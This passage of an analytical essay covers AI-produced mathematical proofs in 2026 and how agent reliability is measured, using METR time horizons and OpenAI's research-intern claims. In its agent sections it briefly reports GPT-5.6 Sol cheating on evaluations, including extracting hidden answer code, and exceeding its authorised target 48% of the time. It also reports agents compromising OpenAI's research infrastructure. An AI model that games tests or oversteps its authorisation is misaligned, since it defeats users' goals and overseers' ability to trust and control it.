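The announcement doesn't mention what tools the model had, such as web search or algebra software, or how OpenAI picked the 4,000 problems. The choice of problems has a large effect on the success rate. Leech and colleagues note that an earlier OpenAI announcement had implied a rate of 45%. The newer announcement also doesn't say how often the model produced a convincing but wrong proof for the other 3,600 or so problems. Outsiders can't run the model to find out, and TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that researchers objected to this. OpenAI says it is working on a responsible release.

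### How many of the results are right

OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 problems (about 234) as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. The full solutions are about 6% of the problems attempted.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts for errors within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). By 10 October, Leech and colleagues had counted 14 more proofs that needed repairs, which they consider normal for research at this level. The share of papers with known errors is far lower than for Aletheia, whose answers to Erdős problems were wrong about two thirds of the time even after its own checker had approved them, but the two figures are not directly comparable. People had graded nearly all of Aletheia's answers, while four days was far too short for anyone to read 722 papers.

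Lean gives much better evidence for part of the collection. On 10 October, 42% of the results had a complete Lean proof. OpenAI promised to add more, and in November the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) put the share of papers with checkable proof code at about 45%. Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements match the original problems across the collection as a whole. This is easy to check for some results. For example, the formal statement of the main result about the Riemann zeta function is only nine lines long and uses the definition in Lean's standard mathematical library.

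Some of the papers also depend on others in the same release. One is about Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether any algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation, if it has a solution in fractions. The 62-page proof relies on two other new results from the release, so an error in either could invalidate it.

### A new code for the Unique Games Conjecture

The clearest evidence of a new idea comes from the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which each variable takes a label from a fixed list, and each rule links two variables so that the label of one determines the label of the other. If all the rules can hold at once, the puzzle is easy to solve by trying each label for the first variable and following the rules from there. Khot conjectured that the puzzle becomes extremely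 hard if a few rules have to fail. With enough labels, no fast algorithm could even distinguish puzzles in which nearly all the rules can hold from those in which almost none can, assuming P ≠ NP.

The conjecture matters because, if true, it would limit how well fast algorithms can solve other problems. One example is Max Cut, which involves dividing the points of a network into two groups with as many links as possible running between them. A fast algorithm from the 1990s always gets at least 87.8% of the maximum. If Khot's conjecture is true, no fast algorithm can guarantee more.

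Proofs in this area often write each label as a long string of bits, using a code that lets a test check the string by reading only a few positions, some of them altered by random noise. Researchers had several standard codes, including the "long code" and the "short code", but the model used neither. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who has worked on the conjecture for much of her career, read the paper on the night of its release, and Aaronson, her husband, published her reactions. She wrote that it "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test", built by a recursive construction that she called "alien craziness". The release also contains direct proofs for Max Cut and a wide class of similar problems that don't need the conjecture.

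Moshkovitz knew the standard approaches very well and didn't recognise this one, so it is hard to argue that the model merely combined familiar steps in an obvious way. But this was only her first reaction, and she found the paper almost unreadable. She also suspects that a more natural proof exists, using a code that people had already considered. The proof has a Lean certificate, so readers can trust that the construction works even if they find it strange.

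### The Riemann hypothesis

The results about the Riemann hypothesis are more important than the Unique Games proof, but it is less clear how original they are or how much people contributed. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, 1 + 1/2<sup>s</sup> + 1/3<sup>s</sup> + ..., which mathematicians extend to complex values of s. The values of s at which the function equals zero, called its zeros, determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, all the zeros lie in a vertical strip where the real part of s is between 0 and 1. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all the zeros in this strip lie on its centre line, where the real part is 1/2.

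Until this autumn, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from thin regions along the edges of the strip, and these regions narrow further up. A 199-page paper in the October release proves that no zeros have a real part above 7/8. By symmetry, none have a real part below 1/8 either, so a quarter of the strip is empty. The number of primes below x can therefore differ from the predicted number by at most roughly x<sup>7/8</sup>. For x = 10<sup>24</sup>, there are about 1.8 × 10<sup>22</sup> primes, and the possible error is about 10<sup>21</sup>, ignoring constants and logarithms. The full hypothesis would reduce that error to about 10<sup>12</sup>.

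The mathematician Tim Santens wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that he had thought such a result was "complete science fiction". Leech and colleagues quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who said nobody had imagined proving it without also proving the full hypothesis. But they also quote a verdict of "nothing much" on its originality, and add a question mark. The paper introduces a new sieve, a method of counting numbers by filtering out unwanted ones, but describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. If that is right, the most surprising theorem in the release came from a fairly modest idea that many experts had missed.

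This is also the one paper that OpenAI says did not come from its standard procedure. Leech and colleagues take this to mean it needed far more than three hours of computation. It could also mean that people gave the model more guidance.

The full hypothesis was proved on 20 November, six weeks after the October release. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) credits Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, "working with internal Claude models", which leaves unclear how much Claude contributed. On the autonomy scale of Feng and colleagues, the proof would be at level A if Alpöge mainly chose the goal and checked the output, and at level C if he and Claude both contributed essential ideas. It would be a landmark either way, but it would be as strong an example as the unit distance proof of AI producing a result by itself only if it were at level A.

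### Local smoothing and Kakeya sets

On 18 October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge had posed in 1991. Waves can converge on a point and briefly become much higher there. The conjecture is, roughly, that they can't stay focused, so a wave averaged over a period of time must be much less concentrated than at its most focused moment.

This has consequences for the Kakeya conjecture, which seems unrelated. A Kakeya set in ordinary space contains a segment of length 1 in every direction, like the region a needle sweeps out as it turns to point every way. Such a set can have zero volume, but the conjecture is that it must still have fractal dimension 3, so it can't be as thin as a surface.

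The connection is that one can split a wave into pieces that each travel along a thin tube. If tubes pointing in many directions could crowd into a very small region, the wave would stay concentrated there for longer than local smoothing allows. Mathematicians had worked out these implications long before, but they did not prove the Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions until 2025. The new result settles it in every dimension, along with Stein's restriction conjecture, another central problem. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) presents the proof in ordinary prose and in Lean, with the Lean version ready a day after the prose version.

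AlphaEvolve constructed examples of Kakeya sets in finite number systems. The October theorem concerns all Kakeya sets, including ones nobody will ever write down, so no number of examples could have proved it.

### The exponent of matrix multiplication

The matrix multiplication results of October and November include both kinds of mathematics. The method taught in schools takes about n³ operations for two n by n matrices, and decades of work had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.371. The lowest possible exponent is at least 2 because the answer has n² entries, and many researchers expected it to be exactly 2.

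OpenAI's model found a method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, which the company published in October. For matrices with a million rows, this takes about 3 × 10<sup>13</sup> operations instead of 1.7 × 10<sup>14</sup>, ignoring constant factors, which are often enormous for such methods. A paper released on 24 November proved that no method can have a smaller exponent. According to Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026), outside researchers have independently proved the October result, and OpenAI has formalised the exponent in Lean.

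The October half is an algorithm, the sort of thing AlphaEvolve looks for, but the November half has to rule out every possible algorithm. It also contradicts what many experts believed. The October release included a positive answer to a question about quantum computing that Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg had posed in 2007, and Aaronson wrote that most researchers had expected the opposite. A model that only repeated the opinions in its training data would have tried to prove the wrong answer in both cases.

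### Why the permanent is hard

The determinant of a 2 by 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) is ad − bc, and its permanent is ad + bc. For larger matrices, both are sums of many products, and the only difference is that half of the products in the determinant have minus signs.

Those minus signs make the determinant easy to compute. One can subtract multiples of one row from another, without changing the answer, until most of the entries are zero. This takes about n³ steps. No such trick works for the permanent, and the best known methods take roughly n × 2<sup>n</sup> steps. For a 50 by 50 matrix, that is about 125,000 steps for the determinant and 5.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> for the permanent.

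In the late 1970s, Leslie Valiant conjectured that VP ≠ VNP, which implies that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of n. Herbst describes the conjecture in *167 Years, Then a Week* (2026) as a warm-up for P ≠ NP, which concerns every kind of computation and remains open. On 23 November, Anthropic released an AI-written proof of Valiant's conjecture, and OpenAI followed with its own. Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that both proofs have Lean versions. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called the result the most important of the year in computational complexity, "for now", in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026).

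Two companies proved the same theorem at almost the same time, which makes it less likely that the first proof was a lucky accident. This evidence is weaker if OpenAI's model found its proof after Anthropic's came out, because searching for a proof is easier once one is known to exist.

Proving that something is impossible was long considered the hardest part of the subject, because there might always be a clever algorithm that no one has found. Systems like AlphaEvolve are also poorly suited to such proofs. AlphaEvolve, for example, could not prove that its olympiad tiling was the best possible.

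### 3SUM and shortest paths

The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. After sorting the list, one can fix each number in turn and look for the other two by moving inwards from both ends, which takes about n² steps in total. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two places on a map with n places, and the standard method takes about n³ steps. Computer scientists had long assumed that nobody could reduce either exponent. They used these assumptions to argue that many other problems were hard too, by showing that a faster solution to any of them would also speed up 3SUM or shortest paths.

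Both assumptions are false. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) reduces the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for APSP. These savings have no practical value, since for a list of a billion numbers the new 3SUM exponent saves less than 2% of the steps, before counting the method's extra work. But any saving in the exponent refutes the assumption, so the arguments that rely on it no longer show that other problems are hard. OpenAI's October release has similar results for multiplying whole numbers and computing the Fourier transform, both of which can now be done in very slightly less than n log n steps. Aaronson notes that the old barrier had stood since the 1960s.

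An internal Anthropic model found the original proof, which was the central breakthrough. Vassilevska Williams explained in a note on the paper that she and Alman then simplified the proof and improved the exponents. They signed the paper and so could answer questions about it, which nobody could do for most of OpenAI's manuscripts.

### Do AI systems only find constructions?

Before this autumn, it was reasonable to say that AI was good at searching for objects but not at proving general theorems. AlphaEvolve's records were all constructions or algorithms, and the unit distance disproof was a counterexample. On this view, proving a general theorem requires understanding why something always holds, which a search can't provide.

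djbinder's count is the best test of this claim so far. It ranks open problems by how often papers mention them, and finds that 32 of the 100 most-discussed were resolved in the six months to December, by AI or by people with heavy AI assistance. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade. Leech and colleagues found nearly the same share in OpenAI's release, where 78 of the 372 results, or 21%, were counterexamples.

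The number of mentions is an imperfect measure of importance, since it favours old and famous problems with short statements, which AI companies also have the most reason to attempt. But a different ranking gives a similar impression. The October release contains apparent proofs for 90 of the 500 problems on ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), a list that language models produced by comparing problems in pairs, much as Co-Scientist ranks hypotheses. ProofAtlas warns that the list isn't an expert consensus. Still, the overall picture would be badly misleading only if both lists were wrong in the same direction.

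One weakness in the argument from these counts is that not all constructions are counterexamples. Faster algorithms and new codes are constructions too, so more than a fifth of the results must depend on finding some clever object. In the Unique Games proof, the object was the main idea. But human mathematicians also prove general theorems by inventing objects, and at least four results from these two months make claims about every case: the Riemann hypothesis, local smoothing, the lower bound for matrix multiplication and VP ≠ VNP. The claim that AI can only search for constructions is no longer tenable.

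One could rescue a version of it by treating a proof as an object too, with Lean as the evaluator and the model searching proofs as AlphaEvolve searches programs, but this stretches the word "search" a long way. AlphaEvolve depends on scores that reward near misses, while a proof in Lean either passes or fails. Where the order of events is known, the Lean version also came after the proof. The model behind OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, released in August, formalised its arguments after people had used it to prepare the manuscripts, and the local smoothing proof went into Lean the day after the model found it. Automatic checkers may well have played a part in training these models, but in those cases Lean doesn't seem to have guided the search for the proof.

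### Old techniques and missing credit

AI has made less impressive progress on elliptic curves, which are equations such as y² = x³ − 2. This one has the solution x = 3, y = 5. The tangent to the curve at that point meets the curve again at x = 129/100, y = 383/1000, which is another solution, and repeating such steps gives infinitely many solutions in fractions. The rank of a curve is the number of independent solutions that can each generate infinitely many others in this way. For y² = x³ − 2 it is 1. Nobody knows whether ranks can be arbitrarily large.

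Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record for the rank of an elliptic curve from at least 29 to at least 32. According to *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026), in Quanta Magazine, the searches used a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. A human idea and extensive searching produced three new records but did not answer the main question. This is much closer to AlphaEvolve's work than to the Unique Games proof, and it shows that the autumn's progress was uneven.

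Other results reused human ideas less visibly. The mathematician Roman Sauer's favourite trick is to replace a curved space with a more flexible object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave in the long run. He told Proofs and Prompts that this trick, and two papers that use it, appear in OpenAI's "deeply creative" solutions to two very different problems. Seeing that a technique from one area works in another is a normal form of mathematical originality, and Sauer, who was stunned by the solutions, didn't treat it as copying. He could recognise his contribution because the model had cited it or used it openly, but other people may not be able to recognise theirs.

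On 26 October, OpenAI released a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of another Millennium Prize problem. A committee of five experts accepted the proof in November but found a more serious problem with it. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues complained that the proof rests on earlier human work that had not received proper credit.

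The unit distance paper had a similar fault, and Moshkovitz found many of the citations in the Unique Games paper irrelevant and confusing. OpenAI has promised better citations in future releases. Until then, readers may give the model too much credit. The Yang–Mills proof is certainly a new result, but the model may have contributed less of its central idea than a first reading suggests.

### Proofs that hardly anyone understands

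The day after the October release, Aaronson wrote that humans appeared to have understood almost none of the proofs. Moshkovitz had to ask GPT-6 Astra to explain the Unique Games paper. It pieced together a reasonable statement of how the new code behaves from claims scattered throughout the text. OpenAI has described the manuscripts as "raw research data", and the mathematicians advising it called the release "the beginning, not the completion", as Constantin reported in *OpenAI maths release* (2026). The company plans to pay for workshops and conferences to study the results.

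A group called the Association for Human Mathematics condemned the release, writing, "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson considers this position untenable because anyone is free to work on an open problem and the group had not explained why the public would benefit if AI companies held back. He does agree that understanding matters. He expects no direct practical use for any of the results as they stand, but thinks mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 could do many new things with them, some practical.

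Gallagher (2026), head of the French Mathematical Society, makes a harder criticism to answer in *Slow Maths*. She compares the use of AI in mathematics to doping in sport and puts much of the blame on mathematicians. For years they had rewarded technical skill, long publication lists and solutions to famous problems, often at the expense of the substance of the work and its collective nature. If the profession had valued shared understanding more, it would have had less reason to treat a large number of unread proofs as its greatest success.

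A proof that nobody understands still seems to count as a discovery. Once Lean has checked the proof and someone has checked the statement, people know something they didn't know before, and they can build on it without following every step. Four other papers in the October release cite the result about the zeta function, and outside researchers wrote a follow-up within weeks. But without understanding a proof, people can't apply its method to a new problem unless they leave that to the model as well.

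## How reliable agents were when each result came

Comparing dates can show whether AI made discoveries before agents were reliable. When Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025, the best agents succeeded only about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Agents have improved greatly since then, but whether they are now reliable enough depends on the success rate required.

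### What a time horizon measures

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the best-known measure of agents in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025). The researchers timed skilled people on a set of tasks and then gave the same tasks to AI agents. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, at which the model succeeds half the time. Its 80% horizon, the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is always shorter.

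A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and they have clear instructions and automatic scoring. Paid work is usually messier, and METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks.

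Comparing the 50% and 80% horizons helps separate reliability from capability. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which collects METR's figures, lists a 50% horizon of 5.9 hours for GPT-5.2 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two months later. But their 80% horizons were nearly the same, at 66 and 70 minutes. The newer model could sometimes do much longer tasks, but the tasks it could do reliably were hardly longer. The margins of error are wide, so this is only suggestive.

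### Discoveries and agents, date by date

The 50% horizons for 2025 come from METR (2026) and its larger set of 228 tasks, except Grok 4's, which comes from the older set. Those for May 2026 come from Metavert. The first computer-use score comes from AI Productivity. The second comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, as does the score on AutomationBench, a test of professional work. The score on APEX-SWE, a test of professional software work, comes from Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026). The last row's horizons come from METR (2026), which tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, and from an extrapolation in Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026).

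| Date | Discovery | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Computer use | Paid or office work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2025 | AlphaEvolve's records | About 2 hours (o3) | About 20 minutes (o3, Claude Opus 4) | – | – |
| July 2025 | Olympiad gold | About 2 hours (o3, Grok 4) | About 20 minutes (o3, Claude Opus 4) | – | – |
| May 2026 | Unit distance disproof | 17.4 hours (Claude Mythos Preview) | 3.1 hours (Claude Mythos Preview) | 75% on OSWorld-Verified (GPT-5.4, March); people score 72.4% | 45% on APEX-SWE (Claude Opus 4.8) |
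| Autumn 2026 | Hundreds of proofs, including the Riemann hypothesis | 11 to over 270 hours (GPT-5.6 Sol, June) | About 27 hours (extrapolated) | 73% on OSWorld 2.0 (GPT-6 Astra) | 41% on AutomationBench (GPT-6 Astra) |

The 2025 rows have no scores for computer use or paid work, so that year's comparison is based on software tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other kinds of task, including computer use. METR found similar growth on these tasks but very different horizons, so a two-hour horizon in software is a poor guide to the horizon in office work.

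Bloomberg's wording of level 3 requires several days of work. If that means 24 working hours, extending METR's curves gives a success rate on tasks of that length of about 10% for o3 and a little under 50% for Claude Mythos Preview. These estimates are rough because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks, and the 95% interval for Mythos Preview's 50% horizon runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. But it is fairly clear that no agent was near level 3 in 2025, when AlphaEvolve was setting records and two systems won olympiad gold.

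The table probably makes the discovery systems' lead in 2026 look larger than it was, because OpenAI disproved the unit distance conjecture with an internal model, while METR's horizons cover only models it could test and publish results for. According to Metavert, METR judged that companies' internal models in February and March 2026 probably had 50% horizons of at least 16 hours and 80% horizons of three to four hours, compared with about 12 hours and 1.5 hours for the best public models. The bias is the opposite for AlphaEvolve, because its Gemini 2.0 models were already old when Google announced the results.

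By the summer of 2026, METR had trouble measuring agents. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task doesn't allow. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Its 50% horizon is about 11 hours if METR counts attempts that involved cheating as failures, 71 hours if it discards them, and more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes. METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. The lowest is probably the most relevant to reliability, because a user who wants working software gains nothing from an agent that cheats to pass the tests. It may understate the model's capability, since the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating.

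In November, METR published new evaluations with much longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful.

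Results on the other benchmarks are also uneven. GPT-5.4 slightly exceeded the human score on OSWorld-Verified two months before the unit distance result. OSWorld 2.0 is a different test that gives credit for partly finished tasks, so the two scores in the table don't show a decline. Scores for professional work have risen quickly. Claude Fable 5 reached 65.5% on APEX-SWE in early June, 20 points above the previous best. On AutomationBench, GPT-6 Astra scored 41%, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each scored about 18%. GPT-6 Astra still failed most of the test in September, when OpenAI's mathematicians already had proofs of more than 100 long-standing problems.

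### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) that it had an automated research intern, a goal it had set the previous autumn. It defines the intern as a system that works under human direction on well-defined tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher days. That length is close to what level 3 requires, but level 3's definition doesn't mention human direction. The intern definition also doesn't specify how often the system has to succeed.

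The goal may have become easier over time. A summary of Heaven's *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, based on an interview with OpenAI's chief scientist, describes the planned intern as able to handle such tasks autonomously. That could be a journalist's loose wording, but a system that needs directing is a lesser achievement than an autonomous one.

OpenAI's evidence is largely about how much its researchers use agents. By mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, counting a workday as eight hours. This measures effort, so an agent that spends eight hours on a bad idea adds as much to the total as one that spends eight hours solving a problem. OpenAI acknowledges that the overall pace of research probably won't increase as fast as such figures.

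OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed researchers' requests, and excluded uncertain cases. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI's Tejal Patwardhan said at a conference on 29 September that the company's models complete more than a third of day-long research tasks without human help (Constantin, 2026, *‘We now have an AI research intern’*).

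OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) followed in November. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents by then completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a trained model. A manager could fairly safely leave training-run checks to an agent, but not complex inference coding.

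OpenAI chose the goal, defined it, took the measurements and announced that it had succeeded, as Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) pointed out. Fortune (2026) also noted that the claim relied on the company's own metrics. This is a good reason not to treat the announcement as proof that OpenAI has reached level 3, but a weaker reason to doubt the figures, because a company trying to exaggerate would be unlikely to publish how often people had to step in.

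An outside assessment doesn't automatically solve the problem. Anthropic gave METR a great deal of access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers mostly can't check METR's conclusion. OpenAI published more of its data but drew the conclusion itself.

### Why discovery could come first

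Discovery systems can often be useful even when most of their attempts fail, which is usually not true of agents. Suppose a system finds a correct answer only once in 1,000 attempts, but an evaluator recognises the answer when it appears. The chance that 5,000 independent attempts all fail is 0.999<sup>5000</sup>, or about 0.7%, so the system has about a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once. The failed attempts use only computing time.

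Unlike a discovery system's mistakes, an agent's mistakes compound. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes only 37% of jobs with 100 unchecked steps. To finish 90% of them, it would need to get each step right about 99.9% of the time. An accuracy of 99% is therefore too low for long jobs, although it is far higher than a discovery system needs.

Recovering from mistakes helps as much as avoiding them. An agent that makes an error on 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten of those errors also finishes about 90% of the jobs. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and better recovery from mistakes.

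Both calculations assume that attempts or steps are independent, which is only partly true. According to METR, for example, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. More attempts would help only with the mixed group, where retries can turn a small chance of success into a near certainty.

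The second calculation underestimates how often agents finish long tasks. If agents finish 46% of three-hour tasks and errors occur at a constant rate, they should finish only about 13% of eight-hour tasks. Patwardhan's figure for day-long tasks was more than a third. The two figures come from different months and perhaps different kinds of task, but the gap is large enough to suggest that agents repair many of their errors, and that the kind of task often matters more than its length.

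The evaluator also has to be very accurate when correct answers are rare. If one attempt in 1,000 is right and the evaluator accepts one wrong answer in 1,000, about half of the accepted answers will be wrong. Aletheia's checker had this problem with the Erdős problems. A Lean proof avoids most of these errors, which helps explain why AI's largest discoveries have been in mathematics.

Researchers can also spread their attempts over many problems and keep whatever works. OpenAI's model made no reported progress on about 91% of the problems in its October run, and the run was still a success. An assistant with that failure rate would not be useful, especially if some of the failures involved sending the wrong email or damaging a customer's records. Such actions are hard to undo, so an agent can't take them 5,000 times and keep the best result.

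For the same reason, a large number of proofs isn't evidence of a long time horizon. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could work on them in parallel. But the unit distance disproof was a single hard proof, and it was probably a much longer task in human time than anything in METR's tests, since experts had failed to find it for decades. The model that found it may have had a very long time horizon in mathematics and a far more ordinary one elsewhere.

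### Whether agents have caught up

The discovery systems were clearly ahead of agents from May 2025 until at least the spring of 2026. Agents probably caught up around the middle of 2026 by the most lenient standard, which is succeeding half the time at well-specified software tasks that take a person three working days, or 24 hours. Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon was 17.4 hours. If horizons kept doubling about every 129 days, as in METR's trend since 2023, a model would reach 24 hours two months later.

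Agents may also have reached an 80% success rate on the same sort of task, which is harder. Naam cites an extrapolation from other benchmarks that puts the best 80% horizon at 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026, but he thinks such figures are badly misleading about real work. From data on how OpenAI's and Google's own staff use agents, he calculates that the extrapolated horizon is 133 times OpenAI's internal one and 177 times Google's, which implies internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. When the same models are compared, the benchmark estimate is still 33 times what OpenAI observed.

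Naam's comparison may be too harsh, since the objections he discusses include impossible tasks. If 15% of researchers' requests were impossible, an agent would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. People also fail at tasks and ask colleagues for help, so the fairest standard would be how often a skilled person finishes the same work alone. Even so, impossible requests would have to be very common to explain the gap between 12 minutes and several days. Agents had not caught up on real, unsupervised work by November.

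Reliability can also mean that an agent stays within its instructions, which matters more the longer it works alone. In July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down the service it used for training. In a test without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time when faced with a difficult or impossible task, while GPT-6 Astra never did. However, one test can't cover all the ways an agent might exceed its instructions over several days.

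By the autumn, it made less sense to treat discovery systems and agents as separate. OpenAI sells GPT-6 Astra as an agent for office work, and it scored 41% on AutomationBench. The same model helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, improving on the previous best bound of 240.

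## Whether solving problems set by people counts as innovation

AI systems solved open problems well before agents could work unsupervised for days. But this means AI reached the innovator level before the agent level only if solving problems set by people counts as innovation. The main cases compare as follows.

| Case | Who chose the problem | Who framed it | Who decided the steps | Who checked the result | How new it was |
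| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Olympiad gold | The organisers | The organisers | Mostly the model | Human graders | Not new, since the organisers had solutions |
| AlphaEvolve | Mathematicians and Google's engineers | The same people | A scaffold, LLMs and evolved programs | Mostly an evaluator | New objects and algorithms, mainly from known techniques |
| Co-Scientist | Biologists | Mostly the biologists | A supervisor model with set components | Experts, then laboratories | Mostly short steps from published work |
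| AI Scientist-v2 | The system, within a theme | The system | An LLM within four fixed stages | LLMs and reviewers, who missed a flaw | A minor negative result |
| Robin | People, who named a disease | Mostly Robin | A fixed script | Experiments that people ran | Known drugs for a related disease |
| Kosmos | Scientists, who gave a goal and data | Partly Kosmos | Kosmos | People, using other data | A plausible explanation, still untested |
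| Unit distance disproof | Erdős | Erdős | The model | Mathematicians and Lean | A new use of existing theory |
| OpenAI's October proofs | Earlier mathematicians, with OpenAI selecting 4,000 | Mostly the same mathematicians | The model | Lean for about 45% | From routine results to an unfamiliar code |

People chose the problem in every case except AI Scientist-v2's, and even there they supplied the theme and picked which ideas to pursue.

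The cases differ much more in the other columns. AlphaEvolve's users had to build a scoring program, while Erdős's conjecture was already precise. Lean is a far stricter check than a panel of language models. The ideas range from an arrangement with one more sphere to a code that a specialist didn't recognise. Systems with more say over the problem didn't produce better results. AI Scientist-v2 had the most say and produced the weakest result, while the model that disproved the unit distance conjecture had none.

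### The 1911 test

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, doesn't think that solving hard problems is enough. In the conversation *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), he says that asking the right question is the hardest part of science, and that coming up with a conjecture like the Riemann hypothesis is much harder than solving a hard problem. His test is to train an AI only on what people knew in about 1911 and see whether it arrives at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. He would also want several other examples of invention, such as new physics or a game as elegant as Go.

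General relativity is a good choice because it explains gravity as the curvature of space and time, and very little data pointed to this in 1911. *LLMs can’t jump* (Zahavy, 2026) argues from the same example. Einstein described discovery as an intuitive jump from experience to axioms, followed by deduction from them. Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, thinks AI has mastered finding patterns in data and is quickly mastering deduction, but has no mechanism for the jump. Some researchers explain creativity as data compression, in which the shortest description of the data is the law behind it. Zahavy replies that this can’t account for discoveries made when there was hardly any data to compress.

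The autumn's proofs fit this argument fairly well, since they are all deductions from axioms that mathematicians already accept. But finding a proof is not purely deductive. The unit distance model had to guess that changing the number system would help before it could deduce anything useful from the change. That guess was also a jump, though it led to a construction rather than a new theory of the world.

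Hassabis also proposed the test for AGI, not for the innovator level. In *Fireside Chat* (2026), a transcript from the Indian Institute of Science, he calls it "a true test of whether we have a full AGI system". OpenAI's scale has another level above innovators, so an AI could fail the test, as almost every physicist alive in 1911 would have, and still be an innovator (level 4).

A model trained on all the physics up to 1911 would also have read the question and the beginning of the answer. In 1907 Einstein published the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent, and in 1911 he used it to predict that the sun bends starlight. The model would still have to find the right geometry and equations, which took Einstein four more years, but that is closer to solving a hard open problem than to noticing one.

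The Riemann hypothesis also doesn't clearly support the view that posing a problem is harder than solving it. Riemann stated it almost in passing in 1859, mentioning a few brief attempts at a proof, and the proof took 167 years. Hassabis could fairly answer that the real achievement was the rest of Riemann's paper, which connected the zeros of the zeta function to the primes and so made the question worth asking.

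### Models trained only on old texts

Several groups have begun to build the kind of model that the 1911 test needs, one trained from scratch on old books, journals and newspapers. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) points out that telling a modern model to behave as if it had an earlier cut-off doesn't reliably remove its later knowledge.

The results so far are poor. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report, describes a model that Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained on texts from before 1900. Hla told it about observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. The model once replied that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. Hla also gave it Einstein's thought experiment about a lift, one of the sources of general relativity. The model mostly failed, imitating the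 phrases of old physics texts without much grasp of how the observations were related.

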